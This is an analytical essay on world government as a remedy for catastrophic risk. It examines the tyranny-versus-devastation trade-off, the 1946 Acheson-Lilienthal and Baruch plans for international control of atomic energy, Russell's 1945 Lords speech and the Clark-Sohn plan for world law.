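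This approach keeps the independent states that Caplan considers important, and resilience can help even when prevention fails. For example, better vaccines and air filters might halve the deaths from a pathogen that would otherwise kill two billion people. A billion deaths would still be the worst disaster in history, but it would fall below the 1.2 billion that Bostrom counts as devastation. However, the approach has no way to deal with a state that refuses restraint, and one refusal could still be fatal if the pathogen is deadly enough to overwhelm every defence.

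Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, applies the idea to nuclear weapons, arguing that deterrence can't provide even national security because a state that relies on it risks its own survival. Researchers from a Washington think tank and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a set of 15 war games about Taiwan, 3 of which ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Fifteen games are too few to establish a probability (the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 48%), and players may take risks that real leaders would not. But the result shows that experienced planners can't rule out such an outcome.

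Lewis-Jones partly attributes the survival of deterrence to "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of identity. A country that has long seen itself as a nuclear power with a familiar enemy may find the rivalry reassuring despite its danger. The proposed remedy is "common security", in which the United States, Russia and China would recognize one another's equal right to survive and then disarm. The idea goes back to the Palme Commission of 1982.

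A simpler explanation for why states keep nuclear weapons is that they fear disarming when others might not. If this is the main reason, changing how states see themselves won't be enough. The problem may even grow as disarmament succeeds. Ten hidden warheads make little difference when each side has thousands, but their owner could threaten the world if everyone else had none.

Lewis-Jones discusses two opposing proposals. Campbell Craig thinks that only a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war can solve the problem, and that the great powers must compromise to create it before a nuclear war happens. Daniel Deudney wants states to restrain one another through deep arms control. He thinks they are far more likely to accept cuts that everyone can verify than to give a central body decisive military power. Deudney seems right about what states would accept, but his scheme works only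 as long as they keep accepting it. A world state could stay in place even if they changed their minds, which is also why it would be so dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

### When is the risk of tyranny worth taking?

According to the essay *Singleton*, a single world government would reduce most of the largest risks, but a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk. Whether to accept a world government depends on how much it reduces the chance of devastation, how much it increases the chance of lasting tyranny, and how bad each outcome would be.

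Suppose, using invented numbers, that a world authority would lower the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 4% and raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 1% to 4%. The risk of devastation falls by six percentage points and the risk of tyranny rises by three, so the authority is worth having if tyranny is less than twice as bad as devastation. In general, if tyranny is *r* times as bad, the authority is worth having when the fall in the risk of devastation is more than *r* times the rise in the risk of tyranny.

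The table changes one or two of the invented numbers at a time. The last column shows how many times worse tyranny could be than devastation before the authority stopped being worthwhile.

| Invented case | Chance of devastation, without and with the authority | Chance of lasting tyranny, without and with the authority | Break-even value of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10%, 4% | 1%, 4% | 2 |
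| Devastation less likely to begin with | 2%, 0.8% | 1%, 4% | 0.4 |
| Better safeguards against tyranny | 10%, 4% | 1%, 2% | 6 |
| Weak authority that can still be captured | 10%, 9% | 1%, 2% | 1 |

In the second case, the authority removes the same share of the danger as in the first, but the danger is much smaller to begin with. Building the authority would then be a mistake unless tyranny were less than half as bad as devastation. Good safeguards, however, could justify it even if tyranny were five times as bad as devastation.

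The harm done by tyranny would depend largely on how long it lasted. If devastation killed 1.2 billion people and each lost 40 years of life, 48 billion years of life would be lost. A tyranny that made every year of life 10% worse for all 8.2 billion people would do as much harm in about 59 years. In the starting case, the authority would be worth having only if the tyranny lasted less than about 117 years. If it lasted a thousand years, it would be about 17 times as bad as the devastation, and the authority would not be worth the risk in any of the cases in the table.

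This calculation leaves out the survivors' suffering and the possibility that civilization never recovers. If the disaster were human extinction, the result could easily reverse, because people living under a tyranny might eventually overthrow it. Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also weakens his argument because it includes disasters from which the world might recover, and people have less reason to risk permanent tyranny to avoid those.

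Numerical estimates are scarce. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He suggested that uniting the world might be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent, though he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. His figure covers futures with and without attempts to unite the world, so we can't use it to work out how much a global authority would add to the risk. Bostrom gives no figure for either the threat from uniting the world or the dangers this would be meant to prevent.

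*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, objects to using expected values, meaning outcomes weighted by their probabilities, when the uncertainty is so great. The table partly supports this objection, since modest changes to its invented numbers reverse the answer. But refusing to calculate doesn't avoid the choice, because leaving the world as it is also carries risks. With estimates this rough, it makes sense to begin with measures that reduce the danger of devastation and that states could later reverse, such as verified cuts in weapons.

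## International control of atomic energy: the 1946 plan

In 1946 the United States, which then had the world's only atomic bombs, proposed an international agency that would own or manage every activity, in every country, that could lead to a bomb. The agency would leave other matters to states. Bostrom treats the plan's failure as a sign that governments may not succeed in building such institutions even when they know the danger. The plan is also one of the few detailed designs by a government for a world authority limited to security.

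In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that the bomb was unprecedentedly destructive, that there was no adequate defence against it, and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. Two months later the American secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, which also included Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. Oppenheimer shaped most of the resulting plan, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

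*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The consultants produced the report in about seven weeks, offered it as "a place to begin" and left the details to negotiation.

### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants concluded unanimously that a system in which states promised not to make atomic bombs and inspectors checked their compliance offered no prospect of security. They had begun with this idea, which most people who had thought about the problem favored.

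One technical reason was that peaceful and military nuclear programmes are the same for most of their course. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many proposals for international control began with this overlap. A reactor that heats a power station can also produce plutonium for a bomb. If a state may lawfully run the reactor, inspectors have to work out what it intends to do with the plutonium.

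Inspectors would find it hard to detect a small diversion of plutonium from a large plant. Suppose the plant makes 1,000 kilograms a year and inspectors can measure its output to within 1%. The uncertainty is about 10 kilograms, and a bomb needs only several, so the plant's owners could take enough for a bomb without leaving a clear gap in the accounts.

The consultants gave even more weight to the human difficulties. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. They would see industrial secrets, and every question would imply that the host country might be cheating. Few talented people would want such a job, which the consultants compared to serving in Prohibition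 enforcement squads. An agency that only policed would also fall behind the science, and its staff could not search for types of factory they didn't know about.

Suspicion would add to the danger, because a state that feared its rival was secretly building a bomb would have a strong reason to build one itself, even if the rival was innocent.

Later experience supports only part of this pessimism. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left nuclear plants under national control and relied on inspection, and the great majority of its members have never built a bomb. But Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while it was a member, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty also let five states keep their weapons for the time being, so it never addressed the consultants' hardest problem, rivalry between great powers.

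### What the Authority would own

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb, namely finding the raw material, producing enough material that can explode, or turning that material into a weapon. Under their plan, only the Authority could mine and refine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that make plutonium, or do research on atomic explosives. It would also control thorium, which can't sustain a chain reaction by itself but can yield bomb material once someone has enough uranium.

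States and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. Eventually they could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which is mixed with another isotope of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb. The Authority would own the fuel and lease it out, which would give its engineers a right to visit. The Authority's own plants had to make this fuel first and would generate power in the process, so the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to remain an international monopoly.

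This division was supposed to make inspection much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors would not need to judge intentions, and they would have several chances to catch a secret programme, which needs ore, a refinery, a reactor or enrichment plant, and a bomb factory. If they had an independent 50% chance of discovering each of these, only about 6% of secret programmes would escape notice. The real figure would probably be higher, since a state that can hide one plant may be good at hiding others. Still, the consultants believed that nobody could conceal the whole effort.

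The Authority would have had less power over places it was not already entitled to enter. The consultants suggested that it could take its suspicions to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the state to let inspectors in. They admitted that this left many questions unanswered, and it is unclear what would happen if the state refused.

Newspaper readers got the impression that denaturing, which meant adding an isotope to atomic fuel, made the fuel safe. Twelve scientists, including Oppenheimer, corrected this in a statement that appears in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build plants that could remove the isotope and to process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs. If it had already built the plants in secret, it might need only months. Some denatured material could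 still make a bomb, though a much weaker one.

### A year's warning

The consultants proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, its rivals could take over similar ones on their own. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against a host country, since any United Nations guard would be little more than a token.

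A seizure would also be impossible to miss. The consultants, in a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, estimate that a country would need a year or more after the seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Other countries could use that time to arm themselves or intervene.

Under this design, the Authority could not have overruled a great power, so it would not have been a singleton. It would have made preparations for atomic war visible and left the response to states, which is less than is needed if Bostrom's argument is right.

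Spreading the plants would give an atomic industry to countries that had none, so if the system collapsed, more countries would be close to a bomb. The consultants accepted this risk because they expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway. It ended sooner, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Authority would take over in stages, starting with the world's uranium and thorium. It would get American plants, stockpiles and technical knowledge later, on a schedule that governments would have to negotiate. Acheson's committee calculated that the scientific information needed for the early talks might save as much as a year for a well-equipped country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb. The consultants assured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable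 position with regard to atomic weapons," an assurance that gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse.

### What Baruch changed

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman would not give up American atomic bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan. Baruch spoke to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) contains the text of his speech.

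Baruch kept the Authority and most of its functions, but he asked for it to have managerial control of the dangerous plants, whereas the consultants had wanted it to own them outright. His main addition was a set of penalties that states would agree on in advance. These would apply to having or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating bomb material, running a dangerous project without a licence, seizing the Authority's property, and interfering with its work. He suggested that the United Nations could also punish individuals, on the principles that the Allies were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg.

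Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy and told the Commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He argued that there would be no time for a long debate. A country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

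Baruch had identified a gap in the consultants' scheme, because a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. But his remedy, ending the veto over punishments, may have added little. Punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would probably have meant going to war with it, and whether the other powers did so would have depended on their willingness to fight, with or without a Soviet veto. The change would have mattered more for a small country building a bomb under a great power's protection, since its protector could no longer have blocked the penalties.

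Baruch also set conditions for American disarmament, but gave no dates. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the Authority its full technical knowledge only after the nations had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and established the punishments. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists and give up its own bomb programme while its main rival was still armed.

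### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Five days later, the Soviet delegate's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed nearly the opposite order, banning the bomb first and leaving controls for later. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations reported home that the signatories would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and keeping them, and to destroy all existing stocks within three months. They would also pass laws to punish violators, but the draft contained no inspection system.

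Gromyko denied that this left enforcement to each state's conscience. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a committee of the Commission on 31 July that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But the Soviet Union could veto any sanctions against itself. Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

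His draft would have given neither side much security. The United States would have destroyed its bombs without any way to know whether the Soviet Union was building some. But it would have kept its plants, designs and experienced staff, so it could have rebuilt its arsenal faster than anyone else. The Soviet Union would have had no inspectors to detect this.

On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan at a closed meeting. According to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account, the objection was that the new body would not answer to the Security Council and would decide by majority vote, where the United States had the majority. The Soviet delegation also argued that giving up the veto would violate the Charter, according to a press report from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

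At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for the American plan and none voted against it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The result gave some support to the Soviet complaint. If countries voted the same way inside the Authority, the Soviet Union would lose every dispute over where to build a plant or whom to accuse.

The Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Baruch had agreed that any system must include a ban, but he insisted that a ban could not be enough by itself, according to a December text published by the Wilson Center (1946).

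The plan still needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which had just abstained, and it had effectively failed by early 1947. That June the Soviet Union proposed an international commission that would inspect mines and plants periodically and carry out special inspections if it suspected a violation. This addressed the complaint that Gromyko's draft had no inspectors, but not the consultants' case against inspection, because states would still own the plants, and the Security Council would still have to approve any punishment. The United States later proposed suspending the work of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and most of the commission's members agreed, though the Ukrainian delegate protested to the Security Council.

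### Could any version have been accepted?

Some accounts treat 1946 as a missed opportunity. The Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson 1946) calls the report a turning point that offered a way to avoid the arms race, and notes that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's altered version. On this view, a proposal that avoided the dispute over the veto might have had a chance of being accepted.

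Others think that Baruch made little difference. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was prepared to take the risks that the other required. Documents from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, have since given historians a better view of the Soviet side. According to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the documents show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

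Most of those documents concern the last three months of 1946, when both sides had already taken firm positions, so they can't show how Stalin would have answered a softer offer in June. But acceptance looks unlikely, because the Soviet Union worked on its bomb at full speed throughout the talks. Even the consultants' version also gave the Authority a permanent right to send foreign geologists into any region of any country, which would have been very hard for Stalin's secretive government to accept.

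The order of disarmament may have been an easier problem. Barnard and colleagues thought the timing of the steps could decide whether states accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. The United States could have offered, for example, to dismantle part of its arsenal each time the Authority gained control of another group of mines. Even then, it would have kept its lead in knowledge, which disarmament could not remove.

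### The scarce material behind the plan

All these designs took advantage of the fact that bombs require uranium. Barnard and colleagues wrote that without it nobody could produce fissile material, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, on a useful scale. Uranium is fairly widespread, but they understood that rich deposits form only in special geological conditions. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that makes a bomb possible, so a state also needs a large plant to separate that isotope or a reactor to turn the rest into plutonium. The Authority would therefore have had a limited number of places to watch.

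The consultants thought that enrichment plants would probably always be huge and use enormous amounts of power, as they did in 1946, but added that this was "not a law of nature." They were right to add this, since the gas centrifuges that later replaced diffusion need a small fraction of the electricity and are much easier to hide. The consultants wanted the Authority to do its own research so that it would be the first to learn of such changes.

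The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was less cautious about fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, and said that people might never learn to reproduce it on Earth. The United States tested a large fusion device six years later. By luck, this did little to weaken the plan's logic, because every fusion weapon so far has needed a fission bomb to set it off.

### Safe first strike and easy nukes

If states had adopted the plan before they built large arsenals, it would have helped a great deal against "safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first survives almost unharmed. A government with no bombs can't launch a surprise nuclear attack, so its rivals have no reason to launch one first. If it seized nuclear facilities to build bombs, its rivals would have about a year to respond, rather than the minutes a missile attack allows.

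A year's warning would not have made countries safe. Suppose one country prepares in secret and can build its arsenal nine months after it seizes the plants, while its rival needs twelve. For three months, the first country could destroy its rival with almost no retaliation. To prevent this, the rival would have to invade or bomb the seized plants within nine months, and it might hesitate to start a war. Secretly kept bombs would be even more dangerous because the rival would have no warning. The plan would therefore have replaced the temptation to strike at once with a slower and more visible race, which is safer but can still end in war.

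The plan would have been nearly useless in the "easy nukes" scenario, where anyone can make a bomb with glass, metal and an electric current. The consultants partly anticipated this problem when they wrote that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay, iron or some other common material. The Authority would have to control the world's glass and metal as it was meant to control uranium. Owning them would no longer be a danger signal, because everybody owns them. There would be no mine or factory to discover, and the bomber could finish the work in minutes. The certain punishment that Baruch wanted would not deter someone who expected to die.

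The plan's openness was one of its strengths, but it could have made things worse if bombs had been easy to make. The consultants wanted to end secrecy about atomic energy because states that hide their research frighten one another. When a bomb requires a factory the size of a town, a country that knows the theory can still be years away from building the weapon. If household materials were enough, an Authority that shared its discoveries would be telling the whole world how to make a bomb.

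## World law limited to preventing war: Clark and Sohn, and Russell

The American plan that Baruch presented in 1946 covered only the materials for atomic weapons and left states with all their other arms. Half a year earlier, the philosopher Bertrand Russell had told the British House of Lords that civilization would not be safe until great wars stopped altogether. Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, later worked out in detail how a world authority limited to preventing war might work.

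### Russell's speech of November 1945

Russell sat in the Lords for nearly forty years but spoke there only six times, and *Russell in the Lords* notes that questions of peace and war prompted him to speak. Hansard, the official record, has the full text of his speech on the atomic bomb (*HL Deb 28 November 1945 vol 138 cc68-137*, 1945). He began by predicting that bombs would quickly become cheaper and more destructive, and that attackers might also spray a countryside with radioactive material that would kill everything living there. In time, he said, a bomb of the existing kind might set off a much larger explosion by fusing hydrogen.

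Russell concluded that a scientific civilization could not survive if great powers went on fighting one another. "It is not enough to make war rare," he told the House. If great wars break out at random, once every 50 years on average, the chance of at least one in a century is about 86%. Doubling the average interval to 100 years lowers that chance only to 63%.

Russell thought a treaty that merely banned the bomb would be useless. A government that expected war would lose more by obeying the ban than by breaking it, since it might face an enemy with bombs and have none of its own. He also opposed giving the bombs to the United Nations as it then was, because their holder would have to be strong enough to fight a great power, and the United Nations was not. He wanted an international body with sole control over the use of atomic energy, and he expected it to last once it existed, because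 governments would get into the habit of relying on it.

The speech is weakest on how to establish such an authority. Russell thought the machinery would be easy to build once states had the will, and he hoped that frank talks, perhaps between scientists, would persuade Moscow during the ten years of peace he expected. But he also said that the Soviet Union always found itself alone against everybody else, and that nobody could expect it to submit to a majority. Any authority able to restrain the Soviet Union would have required that submission.

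Lord Maugham, a former Lord Chancellor, replied that a catastrophe might come before anyone abolished war. He proposed giving a stock of bombs to "trustees for humanity", who would use them against any country that dropped one. The trustees could be the members of the Security Council, voting without a veto, or just the United States. He added that no measure could protect people from every future invention, so governments could deal only with the dangers they knew about. Russell's remedy would offer some protection against unknown dangers too, because states in a world without great wars would have much less reason to build new weapons, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

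### Pressure on the Soviet Union

Russell had considered a quicker route before he gave the speech. The Glasgow newspaper *Forward* published his article *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945) twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima. He preferred an international authority that alone could make the new bombs. He thought it less desirable, but still better than the end of civilized life, for the United States to use its temporary lead to insist on disarmament everywhere outside its own alliance. If this took one or two wars, he expected them to be short.

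In his 1946 article "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War", Russell recommended inviting the Soviet Union to join an international government and, if it refused, applying as much pressure as necessary, even at the risk of war. He was fairly sure it would give in.

Scholars disagree about how far Russell endorsed war. After a talk he gave in November 1948, newspapers reported that he wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and he complained that they had misrepresented him. But in a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that he had thought war might be necessary if the Soviet Union kept refusing international control. He said that nobody can make a threat without being ready for the other side to call their bluff. The philosopher Ray Perkins has argued that Russell favoured a conditional threat and never a preventive war as such. Less sympathetic readers reply that this difference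 would matter little to the people being bombed if the threat failed. Perkins seems right about what Russell wanted, but Russell clearly accepted the risk of war. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969), he still maintained that it had been possible to enforce some form of control just after the Second World War, because the arms race had not yet begun.

A rough calculation shows why somebody who hated war could find the idea tempting. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the threat had an even chance of working, that failure would have meant a war with 20 million deaths, and that a later nuclear war would kill 500 million. The threat would cause 10 million deaths on average. It would prevent more deaths than that if the later war otherwise had more than a 4% chance of happening and the new authority would have prevented it.

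The calculation leaves out most of what could have gone wrong. The United States had only a few dozen bombs at the start of 1948, and Soviet troops were in the middle of Germany. A government that signs under threat also has strong reason to rearm once the threat weakens. *Problem of World Government*, a postwar law journal editorial, warns that when one state claims a temporary superiority, others are likely to challenge it and form alliances. Bostrom's suggestion that a dominant superpower might impose protection on everyone faces the same difficulty.

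### Clark and Sohn's revised Charter

Clark, a New York lawyer, and Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, looked for a plan that states might accept freely. They published *World Peace Through World Law* in 1958 and revised it in 1960 and 1966. Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, describes it as a "minimalist" plan of world government, since it aimed to abolish war and left most other problems alone. In 1948, a group led by the chancellor of the University of Chicago had drafted a "maximalist" world constitution that sought justice as well as peace.

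Clark and Sohn proposed amending the United Nations Charter to abolish the Security Council and its veto, put an Executive Council in its place, and turn the General Assembly into a legislature elected by the people of each country. In the 1960 edition, the four most populous countries (China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States) would each have 30 representatives, and smaller countries would have fewer. This was a compromise between allocating seats by population and giving every state the same number. China had about 660 million people in 1960, or 22 million for each representative, while the United States had about 180 million, or 6 million for each.

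Disarmament would take twelve years. The first two would be for preparation, and in each of the next ten, every country would give up a tenth of its original forces and weapons. Equal percentage cuts would preserve the ratio between rivals. If one started with 2,000 bombers and the other with 1,000, they would have 1,000 and 500 after five years of cuts. At the end, states would keep only lightly armed police.

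The obvious way to cheat would be to hide weapons before the inspectors arrived. The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955) reports a talk in which Sohn said that inspectors could control future production but "you can't inspect the past." He proposed a United Nations police force with enough atomic weapons to counterbalance any that the great powers had hidden. In the more cautious 1960 edition, the force would normally have no nuclear weapons, but a separate United Nations agency would keep some in reserve in case a country used a hidden bomb or was about to.

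This force would be the only real army in the world. In the 1960 edition, it would have 200,000 to 600,000 full-time members, all volunteers, with no more than 3% from any one country. Even at full strength, it would include at most 18,000 Americans and 18,000 Russians.

World courts would try individuals who broke the disarmament law, including heads of government. The usual ways to punish a state, such as blockade or war, hurt everyone who lives there. A court could instead jail the minister who ordered a secret missile factory.

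Clark and Sohn also provided for disputes that judges could not settle by applying existing law. A World Conciliation Board of five mediators would try to find an agreement. If it failed, a World Equity Tribunal of 15 people could recommend a solution, which would become binding if four-fifths of the General Assembly accepted it. Baratta mentions the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a case that Clark and Sohn worked through.

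### Limits on the authority

Clark had set out the main safeguards in an earlier book, *A Plan for Peace* (1950). World law would bind people only in matters related to preventing war, and a bill of rights would protect them from the world authorities. The later plan kept these safeguards, and its revised Charter would list the powers of the United Nations and reserve all others to the states and their peoples.

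The bill of rights would restrain only the United Nations. UN officials could not search a home unreasonably, punish speech or deny a fair trial, but a dictator could still do all this to his own citizens. Clark and Sohn accepted this limit because an authority that enforced human rights everywhere would need far greater powers, and few governments of the time would have joined it.

They also limited the federation's revenue. In *A Plan for Peace* the federation would tax private persons directly, but in the 1960 edition national governments would collect the revenue, and the total could not exceed 2% of the world's output. This limit is generous, since on the IMF's projection for 2026 it would come to about $2.5 trillion at market exchange rates, close to the roughly $2.7 trillion that all states spent on their armed forces in 2024. A force of 600,000 would cost a fraction of that.

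Part of the money would go to a World Development Authority to help poorer countries, because Clark and Sohn believed that extreme inequality between countries endangered peace. They may have been right, but the example shows how much "preventing war" can cover, even in a plan meant to be narrow. Their plan would also make the Charter easier to amend so that, as Baratta puts it, the powers of the United Nations could grow.

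Any change to the Charter needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the Soviet Union could have blocked an amendment abolishing its veto. To get around this, the 1966 edition proposed a treaty creating a separate disarmament organization alongside the United Nations, which states could join without amending the Charter. The scheme would still have achieved little without the great powers.

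### The United World Federalists and the McCloy-Zorin principles

Other Americans had campaigned for a similar authority since the 1940s, in a movement that blamed war on the nation-state. In 1947 several smaller groups formed the United World Federalists, which called for a world federal government strong enough to prevent armed conflict between nations, with direct jurisdiction over individuals in matters within its authority. As the Cold War deepened, nationalists attacked the organization as a threat to the American way of life. It retreated to advocating support for the United Nations, arguing in part that this would help restrain the Soviet Union.

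Governments were more receptive to disarmament, at least in their formal statements. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed "general and complete disarmament" to the United Nations in 1959, and talks between the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin led to the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961). Under these principles, states would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order and would supply troops for a United Nations peace force. They would disarm in stages, with no state gaining a military advantage at any stage. Inspectors from a new International Disarmament Organization would have access, without veto, to every place they needed to see.

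The Soviet Union, which had refused to give up its veto over punishments in 1946, signed after the two sides left out a sentence the Americans wanted. It would have let inspectors check the forces a state kept as well as those it gave up. If a country declares 1,000 missiles and destroys 300 in front of inspectors, they can confirm the 300, but they can't tell whether 700 or 900 remain unless they may look elsewhere. Soviet officials thought that letting foreigners count the remaining missiles while the other side was still armed amounted to spying. According to a Wilson Center summary, Khrushchev had told McCloy at a meeting in July that verification should correspond to each stage of reductions.

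The principles contain no figures for the size of forces and no dates, and the two governments had not agreed on which countries should take part in the negotiations to follow. Baratta's description of the result as a complete plan is therefore too strong. In a secret message to Washington, *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Dean recommended accepting the text without the disputed sentence and telling the press that it was "a fairly limited step". They reasoned that a refusal would look like a pretext, and that signing would end the Soviet monopoly on the slogan of complete disarmament.

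Those negotiations produced no treaty on complete disarmament. Baratta attributes this to the insecurity of states in a world without order, and to the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War. The missing sentence is probably a better explanation, since the two sides were as far apart on inspection after signing as before. A United Nations draft of 1978 still named complete disarmament as the final objective but made removing the danger of nuclear war the immediate one. In *Raison d'État v. Raison de l'Humanité*, Vlasic called the General Assembly's next special session on disarmament, in 1982, a "virtually complete failure".

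### A police force that nobody could resist

Even if every state had signed, the new force might itself have become a danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces this worry to Immanuel Kant, who feared that a world government would turn into a tyranny, and to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought resistance to it might cause endless civil wars. The worry is more serious if, as Caplan argues, a world tyranny would have no outside rivals to bring it down.

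Clark and Sohn relied mainly on the limits on nationality to prevent misuse of the force. If no country supplies more than 3% of the soldiers, at least 34 countries must be represented, and a general who wanted to seize power for one nation would need the help of many foreigners. The limits protect well against capture by a single state, but less well against officers loyal to the force itself or an Assembly majority that gives it unjust orders.

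Making the force weaker would create the opposite problem. China and India each have well over a million police officers today, so even lightly armed police in the largest countries could outnumber the world's army. Russell's requirement that the authority be able to fight a great power is hard to reconcile with the wish to keep it harmless.

The conflict is real but less severe than it looks. The force would have to defeat a single disarmed country that was beginning to rearm, with most other countries supporting the force, but it would not have to hold down all countries at once. A force of 600,000 with tanks and aircraft might be able to do the first but not the second, which is roughly what its designers needed. The nuclear reserve upsets this balance because a few dozen warheads would be enough to threaten every country if no others existed. But without the reserve, the only answers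 to a hidden bomb would be surrender or a conventional war against a nuclear power.

### Whether the limits would hold

Written limits on a government often loosen with time. The American constitution also lists the powers of the central government, and an amendment of 1791 reserves the rest to the states or the people. But in 1942 the Supreme Court let the federal government limit how much wheat a farmer could grow for use on his own farm, because the combined effect of many farmers growing such wheat affected trade between states. A world court could reason the same way about anything that affects peace.

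Nearly everything bears on peace. In the 1945 debate, Lord Altrincham listed tariffs, loans, emigration and the choice between arms and social services as inseparable from the general problem of peace. If he was right, an authority responsible for peace would have an argument for regulating all of them. *Problem of World Government* goes further and argues that a superstate that had taken over protecting its citizens would have to step in for every injured person, whatever their nationality, in matters that international law had left to national governments.

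Defenders can answer that a government's powers can grow without being abused. Americans mostly wanted their federal government to do more, and voters could reverse much of what it did. Under the Clark-Sohn plan, states would keep their own laws, schools and police, and could organize resistance to an overreaching Assembly. But they would have given up their armies, so the limits on the Assembly's power would ultimately depend on the courts and on soldiers who refused illegal orders.

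### Peace without justice

An authority that only prevents war also protects the political arrangements in place when the authority is created. In 1958 much of Africa was still under European rule, and Algerians were fighting France for independence. Borders and colonies would have been easier to defend if nobody outside the police had heavy weapons.

Clark and Sohn intended the Equity Tribunal to make peaceful change possible. Its weakness is the required four-fifths majority in the Assembly, which would let any group with just over a fifth of the votes keep an unjust situation in place. A lower threshold would make change easier but would also let a smaller majority impose its wishes on a disarmed country. Baratta adds that even a stubborn state might find it hard to defy a recommendation with four-fifths support.

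The plan is harder to defend when a government kills its own people. In January 1979 Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge, which had killed over a million Cambodians. Under the Clark-Sohn plan the Khmer Rouge could have kept their police, Vietnam would have had no army, and the United Nations would have had no general power to protect people from their own government. But a regime without an army would find it harder to kill on that scale, and preventing wars might have spared Cambodia the bombing and civil war that brought the Khmer Rouge to power. Whether the plan is worth the risk of leaving such regimes in place depends on how many people future wars would kill, and with nuclear weapons that number could be enormous.

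### Community before government

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr disagreed with the federalists because he thought a world community had to exist before a world government could. In "The Illusion of World Government" (1949), he argued that people can't create a government by decree, and that a government can do only so much to unite a divided community. Laws work because most people already accept them, so the police have to deal with only a minority. The makers of the American constitution asked for a "more perfect union" because they already had a union. Niebuhr saw the beginnings of a world community in trade, in the shared fear of atomic war and in a sense of duty to people in other countries, but he thought these ties were far too weak to support a world government.

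He had made a similar case earlier in *World Community and World Government*, an essay opposing a petition by a thousand prominent people for a world constitutional convention. The magazine *Providence* republished it in 2021. His fellow church writer Richard Fagley was more sympathetic. Fagley's *World Government vs. World Community*, written in April 1946, treated the two as long-term goals to be pursued together.

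David Lehman (1958) applied the objection directly to Clark and Sohn in a review also titled *World Peace Through World Law*. He agreed that peace would need institutions like those that keep order within countries, but he thought nations first had to share values, so that words such as "justice" meant the same thing to all of them. He also argued that the level of armaments depends on relations between states, so disarmament would follow from peace and could not produce it.

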